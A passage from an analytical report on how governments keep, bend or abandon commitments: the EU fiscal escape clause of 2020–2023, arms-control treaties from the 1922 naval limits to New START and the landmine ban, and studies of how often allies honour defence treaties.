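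Ministers agreed three days later. In the Council of the EU's *Statement of EU ministers of finance on the Stability and Growth Pact* (2020), they called for support that was "timely, temporary and targeted" and said they remained fully committed to the Pact. Neither document gave an end date.

The emergency was clear. *The COVID-19 crisis and its implications for fiscal policies* (Haroutunian, Hauptmeier and Leiner-Killinger, 2020) reported a forecast that the euro area's combined deficit would rise from 0.6% of GDP in 2019 to 8.5% in 2020. Every euro country's deficit was forecast to exceed 3%, though eleven countries had run surpluses in 2019. The Commission did not recommend opening new deficit procedures, arguing that nobody could design a credible budget path amid such uncertainty.

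The first criticism was that the suspension had no planned end. The European Fiscal Board, a panel of independent economists that advises the Commission, said in July 2020 that activating the clause had been necessary but that a date should be set to review it, such as spring 2021, as Bion reported in *European Fiscal Board recommends review of freezing of Stability Pact*.

On 3 March 2021, in *One year since the outbreak of COVID-19* (2021), the European Commission set out a condition for ending the use of the escape clause. It would base its decision on an overall assessment of the economy, with one "key quantitative criterion", whether output in the EU or the euro area had returned to its level at the end of 2019. It passed over other measures because estimates of how far an economy is below its potential were too unreliable after such a shock, growth rates would look impressive simply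 because output had fallen so far, and unemployment figures missed the many people on subsidised short hours. The Commission forecast that output would return to its 2019 level around the middle of 2022, so it proposed keeping the clause active through 2022 and ending it from 2023. Countries that had not recovered by then could still use the Pact's other flexibilities.

This was a good exit condition by most standards because it was a published number from a statistics office that governments could not easily influence. But the Commission wrote it a year into the suspension and left itself room to weigh other things. Paolo Gentiloni, the economy commissioner, conceded to reporters that "We don't have a set of rules on this matter", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission suggests continuing freeze of Stability and Growth Pact into 2022*. He also denied that the timing was related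 to the coming German and French elections. Ministers endorsed the approach that month, and in June they extended the clause through 2022.

### Output had already recovered

The recovery came sooner than the Commission had forecast. In the last quarter of 2021, EU output was 0.6% above its level two years earlier, according to the Eurostat figures in Destatis' *On the way out of the Covid crisis* (2022). The Euro Area Business Cycle Dating Committee's *An unusual recovery turning into a usual expansion* (2022) found that euro area output was also slightly above its pre-pandemic peak in that quarter.

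EU output was only 0.6% above its earlier level, and the gain was uneven. German output was still 1.1% below its earlier level and Spanish output 4.0% below. Irish output was 15.3% higher, though the accounts of multinational companies distort Ireland's GDP. Ireland produces roughly 2.5% of EU output, so it contributed about 0.4 points of the 0.6. Without Ireland, EU output would have been perhaps 0.2% above its earlier level.

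Even so, the exit condition referred to the EU or the euro area as a whole, and output in both had passed its pre-pandemic level by the end of 2021. The figures were public months before the Commission proposed, on 23 May 2022, to keep the clause through 2023, and the Commission did not dispute them. The European Commission's *2022 European Semester* (2022), which contains the proposal, opens by noting that EU output had regained its pre-pandemic level in the autumn of 2021.

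### Why the Commission extended the clause anyway

Russia had invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Commission argued that war, energy prices and disrupted supplies meant the economy had not "returned to more normal conditions", and that governments needed room to respond if energy supplies failed. It concluded that the EU was "not yet out of a period of severe economic downturn". In the same document, it forecast growth of 2.7% in 2022 and 2.3% in 2023, and advised against a broad fiscal stimulus in 2023.

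Gentiloni gave a different kind of reason. He told Euronews that governments had supported everyone in every sector in 2020, and that the suspension would now ease the move to "more targeted and prudent support" (*EU fiscal rules will remain suspended*, 2022). This is an argument for a gradual exit from crisis support, which the clause does not mention.

The European Fiscal Board (2022) responded in June that the Commission was proposing to extend the escape clause for another year while acknowledging that its own earlier conditions no longer applied. Niels Thygesen, the Board's chair, said that not all member states were convinced but that the Council would probably agree, which it did. The Board had already complained in November 2021 of too much political discretion in starting, keeping and ending the clause. According to Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board recommends streamlining use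 of EU fiscal rules escape clause*, it wanted an independent economic analysis to govern each decision and warned that some governments were adopting permanent measures without saying how they would pay for them. The Network of EU IFIs reported that national budget watchdogs in countries where output had recovered also feared excessive long-term spending if the rules stayed suspended without a compelling reason.

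The Board judged 2022 more harshly. The economy grew by 3.5% that year, and the EU's combined deficit fell by more than a percentage point, to 3.4% of GDP. The European Fiscal Board's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) attributed much of the improvement to inflation, which had raised tax revenue, and to the end of pandemic support. Even excluding temporary measures, spending rose faster than economies could sustain, and most energy support was not directed at vulnerable households. Thygesen wrote that the Commission had been "de facto suspending the EU rules".

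The Commission had some reason for caution. Nobody knew in May 2022 whether Russian gas would keep flowing through the winter, and growth in 2023 came in at about half a per cent, far below the forecast. But that was still short of the severe downturn that the clause requires. The Commission could instead have used the narrower provision for unusual events, as it had in the first weeks of the pandemic. It could then have left the cost of energy measures, estimated at 0.6% of EU GDP in 2022, and of support for Ukrainian refugees out of its assessments while the rest of the Pact applied. The people who wrote the exit condition in March 2021 would probably have wanted an allowance for a war on the EU's border, but they are less likely to have wanted another full year without the ordinary limits.

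### What returned in 2024

In May 2023 the Commission resumed giving governments numerical budget guidance for 2024, and the general escape clause ended on 31 December 2023. In April 2024 new legislation replaced much of the Pact.

The 3% and 60% figures survived because they sit in a treaty protocol that members can change only unanimously. The rules for returning to them changed. Each government now agrees a plan with the Commission and the Council that caps the growth of its net spending, which excludes interest payments and some other items. A plan normally lasts four years, or up to seven if the government promises reforms and investment.

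The debt rule became much lighter. Since 2011, countries with debt above 60% of GDP were supposed to remove a twentieth of the excess each year. A country with debt of 140% of GDP would have had to cut it by 4 points a year. Under the new rules it must cut it by an average of 1 point a year over the period its plan covers, and it may have several years to prepare. No government had ever entered the deficit procedure for missing the old target, and in May 2022 the Commission declined to apply it because it would have required too much debt reduction too soon. The new rules also reduced fines to at most 0.05% of GDP every six months, on the theory that ministers might be more willing to impose small ones.

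After the suspension, the drafters limited the general escape clause to one year. Ministers can renew it a year at a time, but only while the severe downturn persists, and the Fiscal Board gives an opinion on each extension. The clause still does not define a severe downturn numerically, so a future Commission could again argue that a growing economy was in one. However, it would have to do so every year, and the Board could publicly disagree.

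### Enforcement since 2024

In July 2024 ministers opened deficit procedures against Belgium, France, Hungary, Italy, Malta, Poland and Slovakia. Romania had been under one since April 2020 because of its deficit before the pandemic. The rules therefore had some effect within seven months of their return.

The 2024 legislation also lets ministers activate a national escape clause when exceptional circumstances outside a government's control have a major impact on its finances. In March 2025, with American support for European defence in doubt, the Commission invited every member to use the clause for military spending of up to 1.5% of GDP a year until 2028. By November 2025, ministers had activated it for 16 of the 27 members, according to the European Commission's *Commission outlines priorities to boost EU competitiveness* (2025). Legislators had written the clause for exceptional circumstances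 in one country, but most of the Union was now using it for a shared policy. In June 2026 the Commission also allowed limited flexibility for investment in reducing dependence on fossil fuels, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries*.

Germany's deficit went above 3% in 2025, but the Commission opened no procedure because it attributed the excess to military spending, which the defence exemption covers. The Commission reached the same conclusion about Germany and Lithuania in November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages* (2026).

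Ten countries are under the procedure as of that month. For eight of them it is in abeyance, meaning that the Commission takes no further step for now but the ministers' instructions still bind (EUbusiness, *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances*, 2026). Ministers also put cases in abeyance in 2003, but without finding that the governments were following their instructions, which the Pact requires for a pause. For the other two, Bulgaria and Hungary, the Commission has asked ministers to find that the governments have taken no effective action. If ministers agree, Bulgaria, which adopted the euro in January 2026, could eventually be fined. Hungary has kept its own currency, so it could not be fined, but it could lose some EU funding.

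The Commission assessed the 2027 draft budgets of 17 euro countries and found that eight complied, including France, Greece, Italy and Portugal. Germany and Finland were at risk of missing their spending limits, and the Netherlands was one of six at risk of missing them by a material amount. Bonini (2026), in *I Paesi fautori dell'austerità ora violano le regole*, noted the reversal, since the Dutch, Finns and Germans had long lectured southern Europe about austerity. The comparison makes France look somewhat better than it should, because compliance now means keeping to an agreed spending path, which a country can do with a deficit well over 3%.

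The old 3% deficit limit still matters to governments. Italy's 2025 deficit was 3.1% of GDP, and a deficit below 3% could have released it from the EU's excessive deficit procedure. Euractiv's *L'Italie reste prisonnière du carcan budgétaire de l'UE* (2026) called this a blow to Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni, who faces an election next year and has presented herself as a careful manager of public money. The Commission may end Italy's procedure in spring 2027 if the 2026 figures allow it.

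### Two readings of the suspension

On a favourable reading, the escape clause did what its drafters intended. Ministers activated it within days, and governments could act together without any being singled out for breaking the rules. The Commission estimated in 2021 that fiscal support had reduced the 2020 fall in output by about 4.5 percentage points. Subsidised short-time work covered about a fifth of EU employment, and unemployment barely rose. The suspension then ended on an announced date, and deficit procedures followed.

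The 4.5 points, however, measure the effect of the spending, not of the clause. Governments would surely have spent heavily in 2020 under any rules, and few can have feared a fine after 2003. The clause probably mattered because it let governments borrow without breaking their commitment, which gave them less reason to tighten early or to give up on the limits.

On the critical reading, the temporary suspension became a way to replace the rule. The suspension at first had no end date, then was tied to a condition on output, and then was given a new end date after output had met that condition. The old debt target never applied again. In March 2021, journalists were already asking whether a reform would arrive in time to prevent the suspended rules from returning unchanged. When the Commission extended the suspension in May 2022, it promised in the same paragraph to propose changes to the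 rules.

The suspension did not cause the reform. The Commission had opened its review of the rules in February 2020, before the pandemic reached most of Europe, and critics had called them too complicated for years. The Fiscal Board supported the reform but opposed the last extension, so the two were separable. The extra year spared governments from applying the old rules, or openly breaking them, while they negotiated the new ones. Restoring the rules on schedule in 2023 would have shown how hard the old debt target was to meet, and might have led to either a quicker agreement or another failure to enforce the rules, as in 2003.

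The Pact was suspended from 2020 to 2023 and then amended. Suspending it in 2020 was justified on almost any view. The case against the Commission is that in 2022 it had a clear condition for ending the suspension and chose not to apply it. The next exit is due at the end of 2028, when the defence clauses lapse and governments will have to fit much larger military budgets within their ordinary spending limits.

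## Arms-control limits: the naval treaties, New START and the landmine ban

Arms limits are harder to keep than a spending limit like the Netherlands', because a country that builds more ships or missiles than it agreed to endangers those that kept to their limits. Each government's willingness to comply depends on what it thinks its rival is doing, and rivals seldom accept a court or commission with power over both. Treaty drafters have mostly relied instead on verification and notice periods. Verification through inspections, satellites or exchanged data helps each side notice a breach. A notice period requires a government to announce its withdrawal months or years ahead, so that the others have time to respond.

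### The naval treaties, 1922 to 1938

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could hardly afford. In Washington in February 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to cap the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, gives the allowances as 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the smaller share because a treaty would also shrink the American fleet. Without a treaty, American shipyards could have outbuilt Japan's by much more than five to three.

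The five also agreed to build no capital ships for ten years. After that, they could replace ships that were at least 20 years old with ships of no more than 35,000 tons. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* puts the total tonnage of the capital ships they had to scrap, old and new, at over 1.6 million. The delegates haggled over individual ships. Japan wanted to keep the nearly new *Mutsu*, so the Americans finished two battleships that were over 90% complete, and Britain gained the right to build two new ones. In return, the Americans gave up two older battleships and the British gave up four.

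Competition then moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit how many a navy could have, and all five navies soon began building cruisers of about that size. The London treaty of 1930 (text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936. Britain, the United States and Japan also accepted limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy refused them.

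Britain therefore faced a limit that two of its neighbours did not share, so the drafters added what became known as the escalator clause. If a signatory judged that shipbuilding by a country outside these limits materially affected its security, it could notify the others and exceed its own limit, and they could then increase theirs in proportion. This is a matching clause, which ties a party's obligations to what its rivals do. Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep some old destroyers that it was due to scrap.

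The naval treaties had no inspection body. Each navy told the others the tonnage, gun size and building dates of its new ships, and naval attachés watched the shipyards. A battleship hull on a slipway was too big to hide, and no signatory exceeded its allowance of capital ships while the limits lasted. Weight was harder to judge from a distance, and several navies cheated on it. Japan declared its *Mogami*-class cruisers at 8,500 tons, but they weighed well over 10,000 once shipyards had strengthened their hulls. Italy's *Zara*-class cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by more than a tenth. The British got a close look at one, the *Gorizia*, when she had to dock at Gibraltar after an explosion in 1936.

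The treaties ended under pressure from Japan's ambitions in China and from naval officers who regarded the ratio as a humiliation. Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931 and announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League of Nations. Yet it left the naval treaty by the rules. The treaty would continue past 31 December 1936 unless a signatory gave two years' notice, and Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. The notice obliged the signatories to confer within a year, and they met in London in December 1935. Japan demanded equal fleets and walked out in January 1936.

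Its rivals used the two years to prepare. Britain designed and ordered new battleships while the old limits still applied, and laid the first two keels on 1 January 1937, the day after the building holiday ended. Britain, the United States and France also signed a new London treaty in March 1936. It dropped the limits on fleet size, kept the 35,000-ton limit and reduced battleship guns to 14 inches, but the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any Washington signatory had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan refused, so the Americans fitted 16-inch guns to their new ships. The British ships had been designed to the 14-inch limit and were too far along to change, so they went to war with 14-inch guns.

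In November 1937 Japan laid down the battleship *Yamato* behind screens. The ship displaced about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the 35,000-ton treaty limit, and carried 18-inch guns. In February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan to confirm that it was building nothing over the limit, and Japan declined. They had no good evidence of the *Yamato*'s size, but they treated the refusal as a sign that Japan was exceeding the limit. In March they invoked the 1936 treaty's escalator clause, and in June they raised the limit to 45,000 tons.

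Under the treaties, the three largest navies started no capital ships from February 1922 to the end of 1936, except the two that Britain was allowed. The 35,000-ton limit formally lasted sixteen years, but Italy broke it from 1934 with its *Littorio* class. Germany broke it from 1936 with the *Bismarck*, which it had declared at 35,000 tons under a separate agreement with Britain. Tight budgets explain part of the restraint. Congress had little interest in warships in the 1920s, and before 1934 it did not fund the American navy even up to its treaty limits.

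### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, so a single missile could breach it. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other to verify this. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had scheduled.

American officials later concluded that Russia had been testing the 9M729, a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, since about 2008. The Obama administration made the accusation public in 2014. Russia denied it, and accused the United States of installing launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles. In February 2019 the Trump administration suspended its obligations and gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched missile of a kind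 the treaty had banned. Russia said it would not deploy such missiles unless the Americans did, and formally dropped that pledge in August 2025.

Researchers disagree about the lesson of these disputes. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, argues that authoritarian states hostile to the West typically violate limits once they become inconvenient. The UN disarmament research institute's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (UNIDIR, 2019) reviewed disputes under the INF Treaty and two others. It concluded that settling them often depended more on politics than on technical evidence, and above all on whether both parties still believed arms control could make them safer.

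The INF case gives some support to both. If the American account is right, Russia broke the ban while claiming to respect it, and five years of complaints did not bring it back into compliance. But by 2019 Washington also had its own reason to leave, because China had never joined and had built a large force of the missiles that the treaty barred the United States from having.

### New START after the inspections stopped

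New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, it also capped launchers at 800, including those not in use, so that neither country could expand quickly from reserves. The treaty had a ten-year term and could be extended once, by five years, which the two governments did in 2021.

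Satellites can count missile silos and submarines, but they cannot see how many warheads each missile carries. New START relied on up to 18 inspections a year and regular data exchanges to check that number. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine and the United States began arming Ukraine. On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty, which allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but had no provision for suspension. In March a senior Russian diplomat confirmed that Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). Washington withheld its own data in response.

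The Russian foreign ministry said, in a statement carried by the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay, that Russia had voluntarily observed the numerical limits until the treaty expired and that the United States had made a similar commitment. In their last data exchange, for September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, and the United States declared 1,420. American officials told Congress in early 2025 that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. They were not confident of this, and nobody outside Russia could settle the question without inspections.

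In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reported that President Donald Trump ignored the proposal and called for a new and better treaty when New START lapsed on 5 February 2026. Trump also said Russia was "grossly" violating the treaty, according to The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* (2026). The US-funded Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (2026) reported that another reason American officials let it lapse was that the United States now faces several nuclear rivals and the treaty limited only one of them. New START had no escalator clause like the naval one. Such a clause would have let both parties raise their limits as China's arsenal grew.

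The New START limits outlasted the treaty, at least for a while. In February, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Asked whether there was a temporary agreement, the White House press secretary said "Not to my knowledge". Foreign minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would observe the limits only as long as the United States did. When the six months ended, an article in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), reported that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

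Neither country appears to have exceeded 700 deployed missiles and bombers since then. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, counts both as under the limit in November 2026, using the last exchanged figures of 659 for the United States and 540 for Russia. Those figures are four years old, but new silos or submarines would show up in satellite pictures. The American navy also seems to have kept sealed the missile tubes it closed to comply with the treaty, four of the 24 on each of its 14 *Ohio*-class submarines. Howard (2026), in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, still described 20 tubes per submarine as operational in October. Reopening all 56 sealed tubes would take the last declared American total just past 700.

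Nobody outside the US and Russian governments can say whether the two countries have kept to New START's limit of 1,550 warheads. Lewis wants the United States, Russia and China each to pledge to stay at or below 700 missiles and bombers as long as the other two do, a limit that would not require inspectors. China has about 490, and would have about 640 if it loaded every silo, so no country would have to dismantle anything. On 19 November, in Shenzhen, the three presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not agree on any numerical limits.

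### SALT II, the limit that nobody ratified

The United States and the Soviet Union had once kept to limits without a treaty in force. SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, would have limited each side to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, falling to 2,250, with lower limits on missiles carrying several warheads. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay ratification, and it never voted on the treaty.

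Ronald Reagan had campaigned against SALT II, but as president said the United States would not undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he ordered the navy to dismantle an older missile submarine so that a new one would not put the country over a treaty limit. The Soviet Union also retired older missiles and submarines as new ones entered service, although it never made the reduction to 2,250 that ratification would have required. Washington accused it of testing a forbidden new missile and of encrypting test data that the treaty required to be readable.

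In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer observe the SALT II limits. In November it exceeded one of them by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles than the treaty allowed. By then the limits had lasted more than seven years, and the treaty would already have expired. Moscow said it would stay within the limits for the time being, and the two countries signed the INF Treaty a year later.

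SALT II depended less on inspectors than New START did because its drafters chose to limit things that satellites could count. If a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them, even if it actually carried fewer. This overstated some forces, but it let both sides arrive at the same count. New START counted actual warheads, which was fairer, but neither side could check the count once inspections stopped.

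### The landmine ban

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 forbids its members to use, stockpile, produce or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when someone steps on or near them and often kill civilians years after a war. It has more than 160 members, but Russia and the United States never joined. Its drafters wanted it to apply above all in wartime, when armies lay mines. A member may leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice expires, the withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over.

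In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the landmine ban. They feared that Russia might attack them next and had watched its army use mines on a large scale in Ukraine. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. All five left lawfully and had announced their plans at least nine months earlier, in the spring. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty.

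The wartime bar holds a state that is already fighting, but it encourages a frightened state to leave in peacetime. A government that expects to need mines in a war has to give notice before the war starts, because notice given later would have no effect. This may still be the better arrangement from the drafters' point of view, because a government that has not been invaded has to justify leaving to its own parliament in relatively calm conditions.

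Ukraine had not left the landmine convention in time. According to The Express Tribune, President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a withdrawal decree on 29 June 2025 and said his government was "aware of the complexities" of withdrawing in wartime. The government turned to suspension instead. Babel's *Ukraine will suspend participation in the convention* reports that 299 members of parliament voted to suspend the convention until Russia's aggression completely stops. The United Nations' *Depositary Notification* (2025) shows that Ukraine suspended it as of 17 July and sent notice the next day, so the other members had no warning.

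Ukraine's foreign ministry argued that Russia's use of mines had given the aggressor an asymmetric advantage, in circumstances nobody could have foreseen when Ukraine joined the Ottawa Convention, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025). The ministry was relying on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances. Human Rights Watch replied in *Challenging Ukraine’s Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) that this article does not apply in armed conflict. The argument about foresight is weak in any case, because the Ottawa Convention's drafters included a rule on leaving during a war and so clearly foresaw that a member might be in one.

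The moral argument for Ukraine's suspension of the landmine ban is stronger than the legal one. *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (Lieber Institute, West Point, 2026) describes the suspension as an attempt to restore reciprocity with an enemy the convention does not restrain, but finds it legally problematic. *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) compares a limit between rivals to a contract, which one side can reasonably leave when the other substantially breaks it. A universal ban is meant to set a standard for everyone, and a member that responds to a violation by leaving does not necessarily gain from it. For that reason, the Ottawa Convention has no clause that lets members match an enemy's conduct, which is what Ukraine was asking for three years into an invasion.

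In December 2025 the members met in Geneva and concluded that the convention does not permit suspension, as Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reported. They could not enforce this conclusion, and they could verify little because the convention relies mainly on members' own annual reports. In October 2025 the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* had no information on whether Ukraine had used anti-personnel mines since the decree. Because the convention has no escape clause, this report counts Ukraine's step as abandoning the promise, whatever its government calls it.

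### What the warning was worth

| Promise | Notice required | What rivals or other members got |
|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty | Two years | Two years from Japan, and a conference |
| INF Treaty | Six months | Six months from the United States; none from Russia, if it cheated |
| SALT II | None, as it was never in force | Six months between Reagan's announcement and the first excess |
| New START | Three months to withdraw | None for Russia's suspension; five years for the expiry date |
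| Ottawa Convention | Six months, longer in war | Six months or more from five members; none from Ukraine |

Governments gave the required notice when they left openly, but not when they wanted the advantage of leaving while appearing to remain members. A notice period therefore offers little protection against cheating, and it does nothing to stop governments from leaving.

The value of a treaty's notice period depends on how long the forbidden weapon takes to build. Two years' notice was useful when a battleship took almost four years to build, because Britain could start at the same time as Japan. Six months is too short to develop a new missile, and the American test sixteen days after the INF Treaty ended suggests that preparations were well advanced. An army can lay mines within days. After New START expired in February 2026, the quickest way for the United States or Russia to exceed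 its limits was to load stored warheads onto missiles and bombers they already had. This could take weeks for bombers and months for submarines, and satellites would probably miss it.

### How often arms limits fail

Nobody seems to have reliably estimated how often states violate arms agreements. The longest series of accusations is in the US government's compliance reports, published since 1984 and surveyed in New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. The early reports covered only Soviet violations, so they don't show whether the United States complied.

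Lippert's article *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* comes closest to a count of failures. It scores 22 agreements between rivals since 1919 from 0 to 1, based on how long each lasted, whether states still apply it, and whether the parties went to war and why. Thirteen succeeded, five partly succeeded and four failed. The London naval treaties and the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935 scored 0, the Washington treaty 0.4 and the INF Treaty 0.6.

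Four agreements between great powers set national limits without a demilitarised zone or an outside body to run them: the London treaties, the Anglo-German agreement, the INF Treaty and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. None fully succeeded. Great powers did better when they agreed to keep weapons out of a particular place, such as Svalbard, the Åland islands or the Turkish straits.

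These scores should be read with some caution. Lippert scores the London treaties 0 because war followed, although the 1930 limits lasted their full term with only modest cheating. The 2008 ceasefire plan for Georgia scores 1, although Russian troops never returned to their pre-war positions. With 22 cases, rescoring two or three would change the pattern.

Of the 29 European agreements tallied in Lippert's thesis, 10 are in force, 16 are no longer valid, and the other three were replaced, were suspended or never took effect. "No longer valid" includes agreements that expired or outlived their purpose, so not all 16 were broken. But only two of the 10 still in force, the settlement on German unification and the Balkan arms limits of 1996, set national totals for the armed forces. By Lippert's classification, states signed 29 of the 37 agreements on a slightly longer list in periods when they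 were optimistic about the future, so rivals tend to make these promises when they feel least need of them.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 had no oversight of any kind. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that states seldom agree to limit arms because monitoring thorough enough to reassure the other side would often also help it plan an attack. Pledges about AI are hard to check for the same reason, since an inspector who could confirm that a rival had stopped training a model might also learn how to build it. The naval powers largely avoided this problem because a rival could see a battleship being built on a slipway without learning much about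 how to sink it.

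## Alliance treaties when war came

Unlike a limit on weapons, which constrains a government every day, a defence treaty may require almost nothing of it for decades, until an ally is attacked and keeping the promise means sending its own citizens to fight. Since 1980 political scientists have counted how often governments kept these promises. Their answers range from about a quarter of the time to about three-quarters, mostly because they counted differently.

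### How the counts are made

*Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a review for Norway's defence research institute, describes the usual method. An alliance is a written agreement in which two or more independent states promise to help each other in a military conflict, to stay neutral, not to fight each other, or to consult in a crisis. Researchers generally leave out treaties that promise only consultation.

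To test whether states honor their alliance treaties, researchers take a list of wars and look for treaties that bound any of the states involved. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, whose 2018 study is the best known for the period since 1945, used a list of wars between states with at least 500 battle deaths within twelve months. For each treaty, they checked whether the war met the conditions that trigger it, which lawyers call the *casus foederis*. Each treaty that a war triggers counts as a separate case, so one war can produce several.

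An ally honours a promise of help by fighting on its partner's side, and a promise of neutrality by staying out of the war. It violates its promise if it fights against its partner or fails to provide promised military help. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count a state as having fought only if it sent at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 soldiers in battle.

### Why the estimates differ

The earliest studies found that states usually did not honour their alliances. In 1980 Sabrosky put the rate at which they did at 27%, and Siverson and King put it at 23%.

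Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, doubted that alliance treaties failed three times in four, since governments would then have little reason to sign them. They checked the treaty texts and found that many applied only to a named enemy or region, and many did not require anyone to fight. When they compared what each state did with what it had promised, they found that states had kept 74.5% of their promises.

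Italy was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary but stayed out of the war in August 1914. The treaty required Italy to help if other great powers attacked its partners without provocation, and the Italian government argued that Austria-Hungary had started the war by attacking Serbia. By the treaty's terms, Italy may not have broken its commitment, though a researcher who checked only whether it joined its allies would record a failure. In May 1915 Italy declared war on Austria-Hungary, which is much harder to excuse.

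Berkemeier and Fuhrmann applied the stricter method to a longer period and found that states kept only half of their promises. Storm puts the rate for defence pacts alone at 41% overall and 14% after 1945. Storm counts 59 cases before 1945 and 43 from 1945 on, which implies that governments honoured about 61% of their defence promises in the earlier period. Most of the gap between these results and those of the 2000 study therefore comes from the years after 1945. The rest probably reflects the mix of promises, since staying neutral is easier than going to war.

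The newest estimate, by Chiba, Johnson and Leeds in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (2025), falls between the earlier ones. Using updated data and several coding rules, they estimated that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances that wars triggered over two centuries. They also found lower reliability after 1945, especially for alliances with many members, but traced this to a small number of closely related cases.

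| Study | Period | Test of a kept promise | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siverson and King | 1815–1965 | Allies joined the war | 23% |
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Allies joined the war | 27% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | Allies did what the treaty required | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Allies did what the treaty required | 50% |
| Chiba and colleagues | Two centuries | Several coding rules | About two-thirds |

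### The cases after 1945

Storm reprints Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's list of cases since 1945, and some of the violations on it are unusual. The Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 counts as a violation of the Soviet Union's own treaty with Hungary, the Warsaw Pact, and Hungary's treaty with Romania. France's fight with Tunisia over the naval base at Bizerte in 1961 led to three more violations, because former French colonies such as Gabon and Chad did not send troops. France won within days and hardly needed them. The United States had promised to defend both El Salvador and Honduras, which went to war with each other in 1969.

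Large alliances are also more likely to be counted as violated. The list marks the pact between Australia, New Zealand and the United States as violated in the Korean War, apparently because the researchers' source on who fought had omitted New Zealand, which did send troops. If one absent member is enough to break a treaty, and each member independently has a 90% chance of helping, a treaty with two potential helpers would hold 81% of the time, but one with 21 would hold only 11% of the time. The Arab League accounts for seven of the violations on the list, but leaving them all out would raise the compliance rate only to about 16%.

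The requirement to fight probably matters more. In August 1958 China began shelling Kinmen and Matsu, two island groups just off its coast that Taiwan's government held. By early October the shelling had caused 2,596 military casualties on Kinmen. American ships escorted Taiwan's supply convoys, and the United States sent howitzers and gave Taiwan's air force missiles that helped it win the air battles. China declared a ceasefire and Taiwan kept the islands, but the study counts the United States as having broken its promise. The treaty had committed each country only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes", and on a reasonable reading the United States did so.

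The same rule can also overstate how well allies kept their promises. Under it, Britain and France honoured theirs to Poland in 1939 because they declared war on Germany two days after it invaded. But they launched no major offensive that autumn, and Germany and the Soviet Union overran Poland in about five weeks.

NATO is not on the list, which covers only wars between states. Its members have invoked their collective defence clause once, after a terrorist group's attacks on 11 September 2001.

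### Which promises governments break

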